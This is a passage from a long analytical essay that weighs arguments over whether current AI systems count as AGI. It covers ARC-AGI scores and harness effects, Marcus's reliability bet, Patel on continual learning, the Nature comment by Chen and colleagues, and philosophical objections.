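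The word "fails" is ambiguous too. A system may be unable to do an easy task at all, or it may succeed often but not often enough to rely on. It may also lack a general ability, such as learning from experience, and so do well on short tests but badly at work that takes weeks. Critics have made all three complaints, and each needs different evidence.

### Puzzles that people solve without training

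The best-known evidence of outright failure comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019. In each puzzle of the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then must apply that rule to a new grid.

Suppose the first grid of every pair shows gray blocks scattered on a black background. In the second, the largest block is red, the smallest is blue and the others are still gray. The new grid contains seven gray blocks, one of them long and thin. Most people would soon see that only size matters, count the cells where two blocks look similar, and color the right ones. They need little more than counting and a sense of what an object is. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old puzzles doesn't help.

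Chollet chose this kind of puzzle because he distinguishes skill from intelligence. He compares skill to traveling on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to new places, The Decoder reports. He thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs, from which it retrieves one that fits the prompt. On this view, a very skilled model can still fail when no stored program fits. GPT-4 scored close to zero on the puzzles, although years earlier crude programs that tried many rules had scored up to 50%.

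The o3 preview of December 2024 did far better. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that it scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, at about $26 per puzzle. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 per puzzle. These dollar figures are estimates that the foundation has since revised. The foundation could pay a person roughly $5 per puzzle. Two people who took the original private test scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

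Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but declined to call o3 AGI because it still failed at some very easy tasks, which he took as a sign that it differed fundamentally from human intelligence. On a larger set of 400 public puzzles, o3 failed about 9% even at the higher setting, though people found them straightforward. Early trials also suggested that o3 would score under 30% on the next version of the test, where Chollet expected a smart person to get over 95%. OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize could not yet tell how much this had helped.

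### Chollet's criterion

In the same post, Chollet says AGI will have arrived when it is "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI.

This criterion is stricter than a weakest-domain rule with a fixed list, because a critic may add a new task after seeing what the system can do. Failing one such task is enough to rule a system out as AGI, however high its other scores are, and no set of high scores can prove that a system qualifies. A perfect score on an ARC test was therefore never proof of AGI, and by this criterion releasing a harder version does not in itself move the goalposts.

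The criterion is hard to apply because nobody can observe an impossibility. People can only try to invent such a task and fail, and Chollet does not say how long they must keep trying. A usable version would need a limit, such as a paid team finding no such task in a year.

The phrase "easy for regular humans" also needs a number. For ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. This shows that some untrained people can solve each puzzle, but not that most can, since a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed to solve could still qualify.

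ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids, but its puzzles require combining several ideas. According to The Decoder, o3 scored only 1 to 2%, and GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 scored zero. These scores were far below the 30% upper limit that Chollet had estimated. By November, 1,455 teams had entered a competition on the new puzzles, and the best entry solved 24% of them at $0.20 per puzzle.

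The fall from 87.5% to almost nothing is good evidence that the critics' second premise held in 2025. A person who understood the first set of puzzles would not normally be baffled by the second. The comparison is not quite fair to o3, however, because OpenAI released a different version in April 2025 from the one ARC Prize had tested the previous December, and the December scores had required a great deal of computing power.

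### GPT-6 Astra and the missing memory

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a system that finds the solution by chance after thousands of moves gets little credit.

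Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. A critic could reasonably have used this contrast as the standard example of a glaring weakness.

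Part of the weakness came from the way the test was set up, as OpenAI showed in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A program called a harness shows the model the game screen and passes on its moves. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted parts with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output.

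OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for the next model show an even larger effect. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores in two setups, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it keeps its reasoning between requests, and long conversations are condensed.

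| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard setup, Astra mostly does better the more it reasons. When it keeps its earlier reasoning, it scores almost perfectly at every effort setting. This suggests that Astra can figure out the games and scores lower in the standard setup mostly because it has to work out again what it had already understood. Even with effort set to "none", where there should be little reasoning to keep, the score rises by more than 60 points, so the condensed record of earlier play probably matters too.

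Which score should count depends on what is being judged. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models because it is the same for all of them. Some news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores come from different setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this mistake, which TNW had also made, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison, which is still an enormous improvement.

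The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking on the previous move. Letting the model keep its reasoning between turns gives it no new information about the game and no new tool. ARC Prize replies that the standard setup provides everything needed to solve each game and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. That is reasonable to expect of an AGI, but the human testers never had to play without remembering their earlier reasoning.

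A third setup gave Astra a place to write and run its own programs, which the human testers lacked. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where the guards would go. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. They still count for judging what a company can sell, but testing whether a machine matches a person would require giving the person a computer too.

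### What is left of the argument from easy tasks

When its reasoning was kept, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize tested some 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median among those who finished a level. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat better than a typical player. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%. If that is right, people can solve the games but don't find them especially easy, and even Astra's 62.7% may be above average, though the two figures may not refer to the same games.

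ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it warned that a top score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is more complex and open-ended. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. TNW reports that its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

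Knoop's position is weaker than Chollet's in 2024. Chollet could assert the second premise of the argument because he had examples of easy tasks that o3 failed. Knoop claims only that the case for AGI is incomplete. Both gave good reasons to withhold the label, but only Chollet's was a reason to say that the system did not deserve it.

The foundation is also considering how its next tests could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. These may be well worth measuring, but ordinary people don't find them easy, so failing at them would not count against a system under Chollet's criterion. A critic who wants to keep using that criterion needs a new example of a task that people find easy and current models fail. Physical chores are the obvious candidates, if the critic thinks they should count.

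### Succeeding, but not reliably

Marcus's complaint doesn't depend on finding a task that models always fail. His definition of AGI, with its demand for human-level reliability, comes from a 2022 open letter to Elon Musk, who had just predicted AGI by 2029. (In a later post Marcus dates the definition to May 2023, but the letter already carries an update from June 2022.)

*Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* also explains why reliability is hard to judge from ordinary use. Marcus argues that developers have masses of data about everyday situations and very little about rare ones, so a self-driving car can be terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto and struggle in snow. He gives the example of a Tesla that drove into a parked jet worth $3 million after someone "summoned" it at a mostly empty airport.

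A system can have a high average success rate and still fail in most unusual situations. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of situations are common, and that a system handles 99.9% of those correctly but only 20% of the rare ones. Its overall success rate is 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 99.1%. A person who handles 98% of both kinds correctly has a lower average but is much safer to leave alone. "Comparable to human reliability" therefore has to mean comparable in unusual cases too, which a test made up of typical cases doesn't measure.

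Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro made a related point in 2026, when they described an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their final classifications often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers. Two judges can therefore have similar success rates even if only one gives any warning that it might be wrong. The experiment is from 2025 or earlier, so its results may not apply to current models, but a critic could repeat it with any new one.

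Unreliability is a weaker ground than outright failure for flatly refusing the label, because it is a matter of degree and every person is unreliable at something. The critic has to say how often a system may fail, and at how many tasks, and still count as AGI, and Marcus has done this twice.

### The Marcus-Brundage test

In the 2022 letter, Marcus offered Musk a bet on five tasks: following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing long programs without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI managed three of them in 2029. Marcus later specified that a single system had to do all three.

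At the end of 2024 he agreed on a longer list with Miles Brundage, who was optimistic about AI progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dropped the cooking so that the outcome would not depend on robotics. They describe four of their ten tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as requiring an expert and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. Sorted in the order of their list, the tasks are:

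| Who can do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; put published proofs into checkable form |

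If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. The system may be adjusted for different tasks, but ten separate systems would not count, and each task is limited to around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

Both men agree that doing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. So one of the most persistent critics of AGI claims does not hold a strict weakest-domain rule. A system could fail to follow films and novels, which ordinary people do easily, and still pass by doing the other eight tasks. Under the strict reading of the first premise, either failure would disqualify it.

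Marcus seems to think of generality as a matter of how many tasks a system can do. In his 2022 letter, as in the bet, he set a pass mark below the maximum, and he wrote that nobody could claim to have "nailed the general part" with only one or two tasks done. He might still have meant the bet as a test of evidence, privately expecting any system that does eight such different things to manage the other two.

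His test is demanding in two other ways. Only six of the tasks are ones for ordinary adults and experts, so a system can't pass without at least two of the feats at the bottom of the table, a standard that almost no individual person would meet. The bar within each task is also very high. A legal brief with one invented case fails, and under a later clarification, a system must succeed on all 20 papers to pass the proof task. A system that gets each paper right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass that task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). It would need about 96.6% per paper to have an even chance.

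Stated as a counting rule, Marcus's test requires a very high level of performance on at least eight of ten tasks. A system would fail if invented facts spoiled three of them, which fits his habit of citing small errors.

Marcus had also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as writing, when Astra came out in September 2026, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. That was his impression, not a ruling by the judges, who are supposed to take months to decide if they need to. His impression is most likely to be out of date for the proofs, since a computer can check them and AI has advanced especially fast in mathematics. It could hold longer for screenplays, where the judges have to agree on what an Oscar-caliber script is.

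### Lacking the ability to learn on the job

A model could be reliable at every short task and still lack continual learning, the ability to improve with practice. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gave this as his main reason for thinking AGI was not close. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated them 5 out of 10 at these jobs and accepted that at many tasks they might start out better than an average person. But he found that they did not improve, whereas his human editors kept noticing small things and getting better.

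Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone. Normally a student blows into the instrument, hears the result and adjusts. In Patel's comparison, the teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from the notes. Nobody learns the saxophone by reading notes, however good they get. Patel thinks users of language models are in the teacher's position because they can only improve the instructions.

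He admits that models learn within a session. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model what he had wanted, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved. But the model lost this understanding when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve the problem for him. The programming assistant Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

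Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar verdict in an October 2025 interview that Patel published, titled "AGI is still a decade away". In a passage quoted by Willison, Karpathy thinks of an AI agent as an employee or intern and asks when anyone would prefer to give that person's work to an agent. He answers that agents "of course" can't do it yet. One ability he found missing was continual learning, since an agent did not simply remember what someone had told it.

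One reply is that models already have this ability in a weak form. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Patel's essay that people probably learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting a little, which is roughly how reinforcement learning trains a model. On this view, models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but both shortcomings are measurable and were already improving. Greenblatt also thought that most useful tasks had other bottlenecks, such as models getting confused.

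If AI cannot learn on the job at all, that looks like a difference in kind that skill elsewhere could not make up for. But if it learns poorly and improves each year, the critic has to say how well it must learn, as with reliability. Patel himself expected gradual change. He thought companies would release an early, broken form of continual learning long before a complete one, and he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

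### Patel's change of mind

Seventeen months later, Patel expected much faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers, and that by 2030 it would be at least as good as the best experts in every field. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A contributor to the forecast "AI 2027" had made a similar argument in the comments on Patel's 2025 essay, saying that once AI speeds up AI research, an advance that seems due in 2032 will arrive years sooner.

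Patel changed his mind about the future of AI, but his view of current models is much the same. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this does make them less productive. He also called it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. Someone can consistently refuse to call today's systems AGI because of such weaknesses and still expect their successors to overcome them soon.

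### A person who cannot form new memories

A human case can test whether a missing faculty disqualifies a system. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after a brain operation in 1953. He could still solve crossword puzzles and hold a conversation, but he soon forgot that the conversation had happened. He was plainly still intelligent, though he would presumably have scored close to zero on long-term memory storage, the domain in which GPT-5 scored zero.

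So something can lack this kind of memory and still have general intelligence. If a weakest-domain rule includes memory storage, any threshold above Molaison's score would exclude him, and few critics would accept that result. They could weaken the rule, as Marcus and Brundage do by allowing two failures, or explain why a machine should have to meet a condition that a person doesn't.

Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that Molaison was an intelligent man with a severe impairment, whose memory after his operation fell short of their standard, a well-educated adult. By analogy, GPT-5 could be intelligent but severely impaired, and still fall short of AGI. This answer is consistent, but it gives up part of the original argument, because the memory gap would then show only that a system misses a particular human standard, not that it lacks intelligence.

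Patel's argument holds up in a similar way, because he was mainly asking why companies could not use models as employees. An employer who did not doubt Molaison's intelligence could still have good reason not to give him a job that takes six months to learn. The memory gap matters a great deal under a definition of AGI based on work, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, and less under a definition based on reasoning and understanding.

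The two cases also differ in a way that favors the critics, because Molaison could still acquire some skills. Over several days he got better at tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember practicing. His kind of amnesia mainly affects memory of facts and events, and playing the saxophone depends heavily on the kind of learning through practice that it leaves intact. The models Patel described could keep notes, as Molaison could have done, but their memory and skills did not improve between sessions because nothing a user did changed the model itself.

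## Which human the machine is compared with

Two people can use the same ranking rule and agree on a system's scores but still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they compare it with different humans. For example, a machine with a memory as poor as Henry Molaison's would still match one human, but critics who refuse to count that match are comparing the machine with someone else.

Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, says on his blog that law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges (*Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, Leiter Reports, 2026). Published opinions give the legal rules and facts behind a decision but often leave out the judge's political or practical reasons, so models trained on them lack this information. On this task, the models may pass if AGI only has to match a law student, but they fail if it has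 to match a judge.

Test results also depend on which humans the machine is compared with. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, while the best models score 85 to 88%. The models therefore beat the average expert but could still lose to the best experts. The paper attributes contradictory headlines about AI and people partly to researchers' choice of human sample.

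Definitions of AGI also differ in which human they use for comparison. One definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) requires a system to do most human professions as well as a typical human, and another requires it to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult, who falls somewhere between the two. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools that "human level" has no well-defined reference point. The phrase alone doesn't supply one, but researchers can choose one, as the Google DeepMind team did in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school.

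### The argument in Nature

The comment that Chen and colleagues published in Nature in February 2026 is the most developed argument that AGI has arrived, and much of it concerns which human to compare machines with. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do, and assume that individual humans have general intelligence. No individual has mastered every field, so "a human" can't mean one person who is a leading physicist, number theorist and novelist. They think people who demand that much are confusing general intelligence with superintelligence.

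Chen and colleagues say a system needs sufficient breadth, meaning abilities in multiple domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and sufficient depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. They give no number for "sufficient" because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They rely on clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't, however well it calculates.

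They also say general intelligence need not be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or universal, since people also lack some abilities, such as an octopus's independent control of eight arms. In their view, it also need not work like a human mind or exceed human abilities. They argue that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without examining their brains, and should treat machines the same way.

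Johnson quotes Chen's conclusion that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too." The philosopher Kenny Easwaran singled out the assumption that humans have general intelligence as the important step. He was commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous that quotes the Nature comment at length. If humans don't have general intelligence, a model could match them without being generally intelligent.

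Chen and colleagues' remarks suggest a ranking rule that requires strong performance in multiple domains, though they don't state one. This rule demands better performance than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did in 2023, when they accepted passable work, but perhaps in fewer domains, because "multiple" can be far fewer than "nearly all". The domains Chen and colleagues give as examples leave out long-term memory and learning on the job, the weaknesses that critics of the 2025 models relied on most.

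The comment sorts the evidence into three tiers, each more demanding than the last. The right-hand column of the table reconstructs the comparison each tier implies.

| Tier | What a system has to show | Which people can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Most adults |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Specialists, usually in one field each |
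| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Very few |

Chen and colleagues say the best models had already reached the first two tiers. They consider the third unnecessary, since hardly anyone reaches it. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than these models have provided.

Bias is not the only reason we ask for more evidence of general ability from a machine than from a person. One good result is stronger evidence of a person's other abilities than of a machine's. Chen and colleagues can partly meet this objection with the second tier, which covers several domains directly, but an olympiad medal is not evidence about untested domains.

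### What the Turing test measured

The best-known evidence for the first tier is GPT-4.5's success in a Turing test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Nature comment.) A judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. If judges couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the machine about half the time.

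| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the same character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

The character was an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang, usually wrote fewer than five words at a time and did not know much about the world. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities without these instructions but won only about half as often, so the 73% can't be a measure of its intelligence. Jones and Bergen say the test measures how humanlike a system seems and does not directly test intelligence.

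The human in this comparison was a student or an online worker making small talk. Judges chatted about daily life or personal details in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges were especially likely to be right when they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something, so a model had to appear not to know some things to win.

The result still supports the first tier's modest claim that models can hold an adequate conversation. Gullible judges alone can't explain it, because the judges usually recognized ELIZA as a machine, and GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

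### The Riemann hypothesis and the third tier

In February, Chen and colleagues did not claim that any model had reached the third tier. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

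This is at least very close to what the third tier requires. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems because solving them should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true. Whether the proof is also "revolutionary" depends on what they learn from it, and they have only begun to study it.

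Claude also had help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge says he was already trying to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogous case. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude's part still counts, since we don't deny a mathematician's intelligence because a colleague had the first idea. But it doesn't show what Claude would have achieved without an expert's guidance.

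The proof doesn't show that the models of February were AGI, because they were older and weaker than the one that produced it. It is also evidence of depth in only one domain, while the argument in Nature requires breadth as well. Williams warns that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The proof does refute some of what critics said in February. One commenter on Leiter Reports saw no evidence that language models could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any. Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro argued, more cautiously, that AI solutions to smaller open problems mostly reflected rapid searching and recombining of existing techniques. Someone could say the same of the new proof, which Alpöge describes as a descendant of an older argument by the mathematician Stepanov. But by Tao's account, a new connection between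 existing areas is one thing that would make such a proof valuable, so "recombining" is no longer much of a criticism.

### Would any person pass a weakest-domain rule?

The key step in the Nature argument is that a standard no person meets can't be the standard for general intelligence. Everyone is very bad at something, so this may rule out a weakest-domain rule, depending on which domains the rule covers and what level it requires in each.

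The argument works if the domains are fields of knowledge, since almost nobody is even passable at all of number theory, Mandarin, contract law and the cello. But critics usually have broad abilities in mind, such as memory, reasoning and vision, and they may ask only for what nearly all adults can do. The next table shows what share of adults would pass in every domain if the abilities varied independently. If a share p of adults is above the required level in each of n domains, the share who pass in all of them is then pⁿ. The columns use the 10 domains and 47 narrower abilities from Hendrycks and colleagues.

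| Required in every domain | Adults who pass, 10 domains | Adults who pass, 47 abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Better than half of adults | 0.1% | practically none |
| Better than the lowest 10% | 35% | 0.7% |
| Better than the lowest 2% | 82% | 39% |

The real shares would be higher, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. So almost no one would pass a strict weakest-domain rule, but most adults would pass a lenient one with a few broad domains. A model that stores no long-term memories would fail the lenient rule.

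Defenders of the models can still cite exceptions such as Molaison. On Daily Nous, David Duffy likens language models, which forget earlier conversations, to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doubts that such deficits keep anyone from being generally intelligent. As in Molaison's case, a critic can agree and still deny that such a model matches a healthy adult.

### Gaps that a person could fill

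A critic can also reply that low scores mean different things in people and machines. An accountant who can't read Arabic could take lessons, and most of a person's zeros are likewise for skills the person hasn't learned yet, whereas a model may be unable to learn the skills it scores zero on. On this view, we should compare what a person *could* learn with what the model could learn, so pointing out that nobody is good at everything doesn't justify a model's low scores.

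A related objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply in the Nature comment that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. They are right about speed, but both players became masters, so the example doesn't apply to a system that can't learn a skill at all.

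But people have permanent gaps too. Most adults could never win a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad, however long they trained. The critic can therefore require only that a machine be able to learn nearly everything that most people can. This is a breadth rule applied to what a machine could learn instead of its current scores, and it needs a list of learnable skills.

It is also hard to prove that a model can't learn something. Leiter thinks that language models can't learn to decide cases as judges do, because the judges' real reasons never appear in the text. One commenter replied that such a model would lack knowledge, not intelligence, like a law student who has never worked in a court. Another suggested that developers could train a model by trial and error to take unwritten reasons into account.

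That suggestion raises the question of what counts as the learner. A third commenter asks what "it" refers to when we ask whether a language model is intelligent, and sees no natural line between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between two conversations with the same model. If a whole series of models counts as one learner, then GPT-4 was weak at on-the-spot reasoning because the series had not learned it yet, and GPT-5 largely overcame that weakness. If each released model is a separate system, then GPT-4 never learned to reason better, and OpenAI built a different system that could.

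The critics have the stronger argument about models that stay fixed after release. As Patel complained, users can't teach such a model anything lasting, which is a good reason to deny that it matches an ordinary adult. This objection wouldn't apply to a system that kept learning from its work.

### Mistakes, bodies and goals

Chen and colleagues answer several other objections by pointing to people who have the same limitation. They respond to the complaint that language models "hallucinate", or make things up, by saying that this is becoming less common and that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that the models' mistakes can be completely different from human ones. Another commenter there adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where an answer might be wrong, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable.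 The choice of human matters here too, because a professor who judges those limits well in philosophy may judge them poorly in medicine. The reply in Nature shows that an intelligent being can make some confident mistakes, but it doesn't show how many or what kind.

On whether intelligence requires a body, Chen and colleagues say that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, finds the comparison with Hawking unfair, because Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative. Conner thinks the better argument for embodiment is that a general intelligence must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. But that doesn't strictly require a body, since a coding agent receives feedback and adapts when it runs a program, reads the error message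 and corrects the program.

The hardest of these objections concerns goals. Chen and colleagues accept that models generally act only when a user gives them a task, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner wanted much more argument here. A commenter on Leiter Reports explains what is missing: in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task, so a general intelligence must be able to work out what is worth doing. If the user always does that, the user supplies part of the generality.

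Another participant in that discussion replied that models already set subgoals, and that companies probably choose not to let them develop their own goals because they want predictable products. If so, models may be able to set their own goals but be held back by developers, though setting subgoals for someone else's task is only weak evidence of that ability. The ability matters more if models are compared with the founder of a company, who constantly has to decide what is worth doing, than if they are compared with an employee who carries out assignments well and may rarely need to decide this.

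One commenter on Leiter Reports suggests a more radical change to the comparison. Language models have far more data, memory and energy than any person, so perhaps we should compare them with people only on equal resources. Otherwise, the commenter says, it is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. Equal resources are a fair demand when measuring a machine's efficiency. But Chen and colleagues treat efficiency as separate from intelligence, and someone who only wants to know what a machine can do has no reason to limit its resources.

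### Objections about what to count

The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that the Nature comment uses two standards. It first describes general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But when critics mention tasks that need a body, it dismisses the requirement as bias in favor of humans. Story finds this puzzling because the comment itself chose a human standard. A disembodied alien might be intelligent, but if controlling one's movements is a core cognitive ability, the alien can't do every cognitive task a human can.

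Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, or that moving is not a cognitive task. They would then have to say which tasks count and why. They could also drop the opening definition and keep only the later one, under which humans are a clear example of general intelligence rather than a checklist. That would be consistent, but it would weaken the claim, because a system could have broad and deep abilities, as humans do, while lacking many particular abilities that every adult has.

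In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects to the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence. Magnus calls such intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. Magnus also objects to moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", because many people use "AGI" to mean superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject a single scale of intelligence and expect AI's abilities to be uneven across domains. If they are right, comparing AI with an expert instead of an average adult changes the required level but doesn't settle how to combine performance across domains.

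Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro argued in a letter to Nature, and in a longer version on Marcus's site, that Chen and colleagues had redefined AGI. They cited Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition emphasizes flexibility over test results, but it doesn't compare the system with any human. It also treats intelligence as a matter of degree, so deciding whether a system is AGI requires a separate standard of comparison.

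They also list failings of current systems, such as struggling with long tasks and needing people to set up and correct their work. Better systems could overcome these failings, and someone could measure whether they had.

### Objections that better performance can't answer

Other critics would not change their minds no matter which human a machine outperformed. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argued on both blogs that intelligence can't just be a matter of producing the right output. He used an old thought experiment about an enormous table that lists every possible typed conversation with a sensible next reply. A machine that only looked up replies in the table could pass any test conducted by keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent.

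Nobody could build such a table. An alphabet of 30 characters allows 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, texts of 1,000 characters, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says the example only has to be conceivable. That is enough to refute a *definition* of intelligence as behavior. But Chen and colleagues use behavior as evidence, and a physically impossible explanation does little to weaken evidence. Claude can't have looked up a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because no proof was known.

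Maudlin's second argument does apply to evidence. We can infer intelligence from another person's behavior because we know that the person has a brain and grew up much as we did. We know that engineers built language models very differently, so the same behavior from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence. Similarly, a shopper can recognize fruit at a glance, but not in a shop that may be full of convincing imitations. Maudlin would more readily accept an alien as intelligent, because it would presumably have evolved.

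This point about evidence is sound, and it gives a reason to demand more from a machine than from a person. But when another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough on its own, Maudlin answered "No, of course not." Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes the disputed point, that the models are unintelligent.

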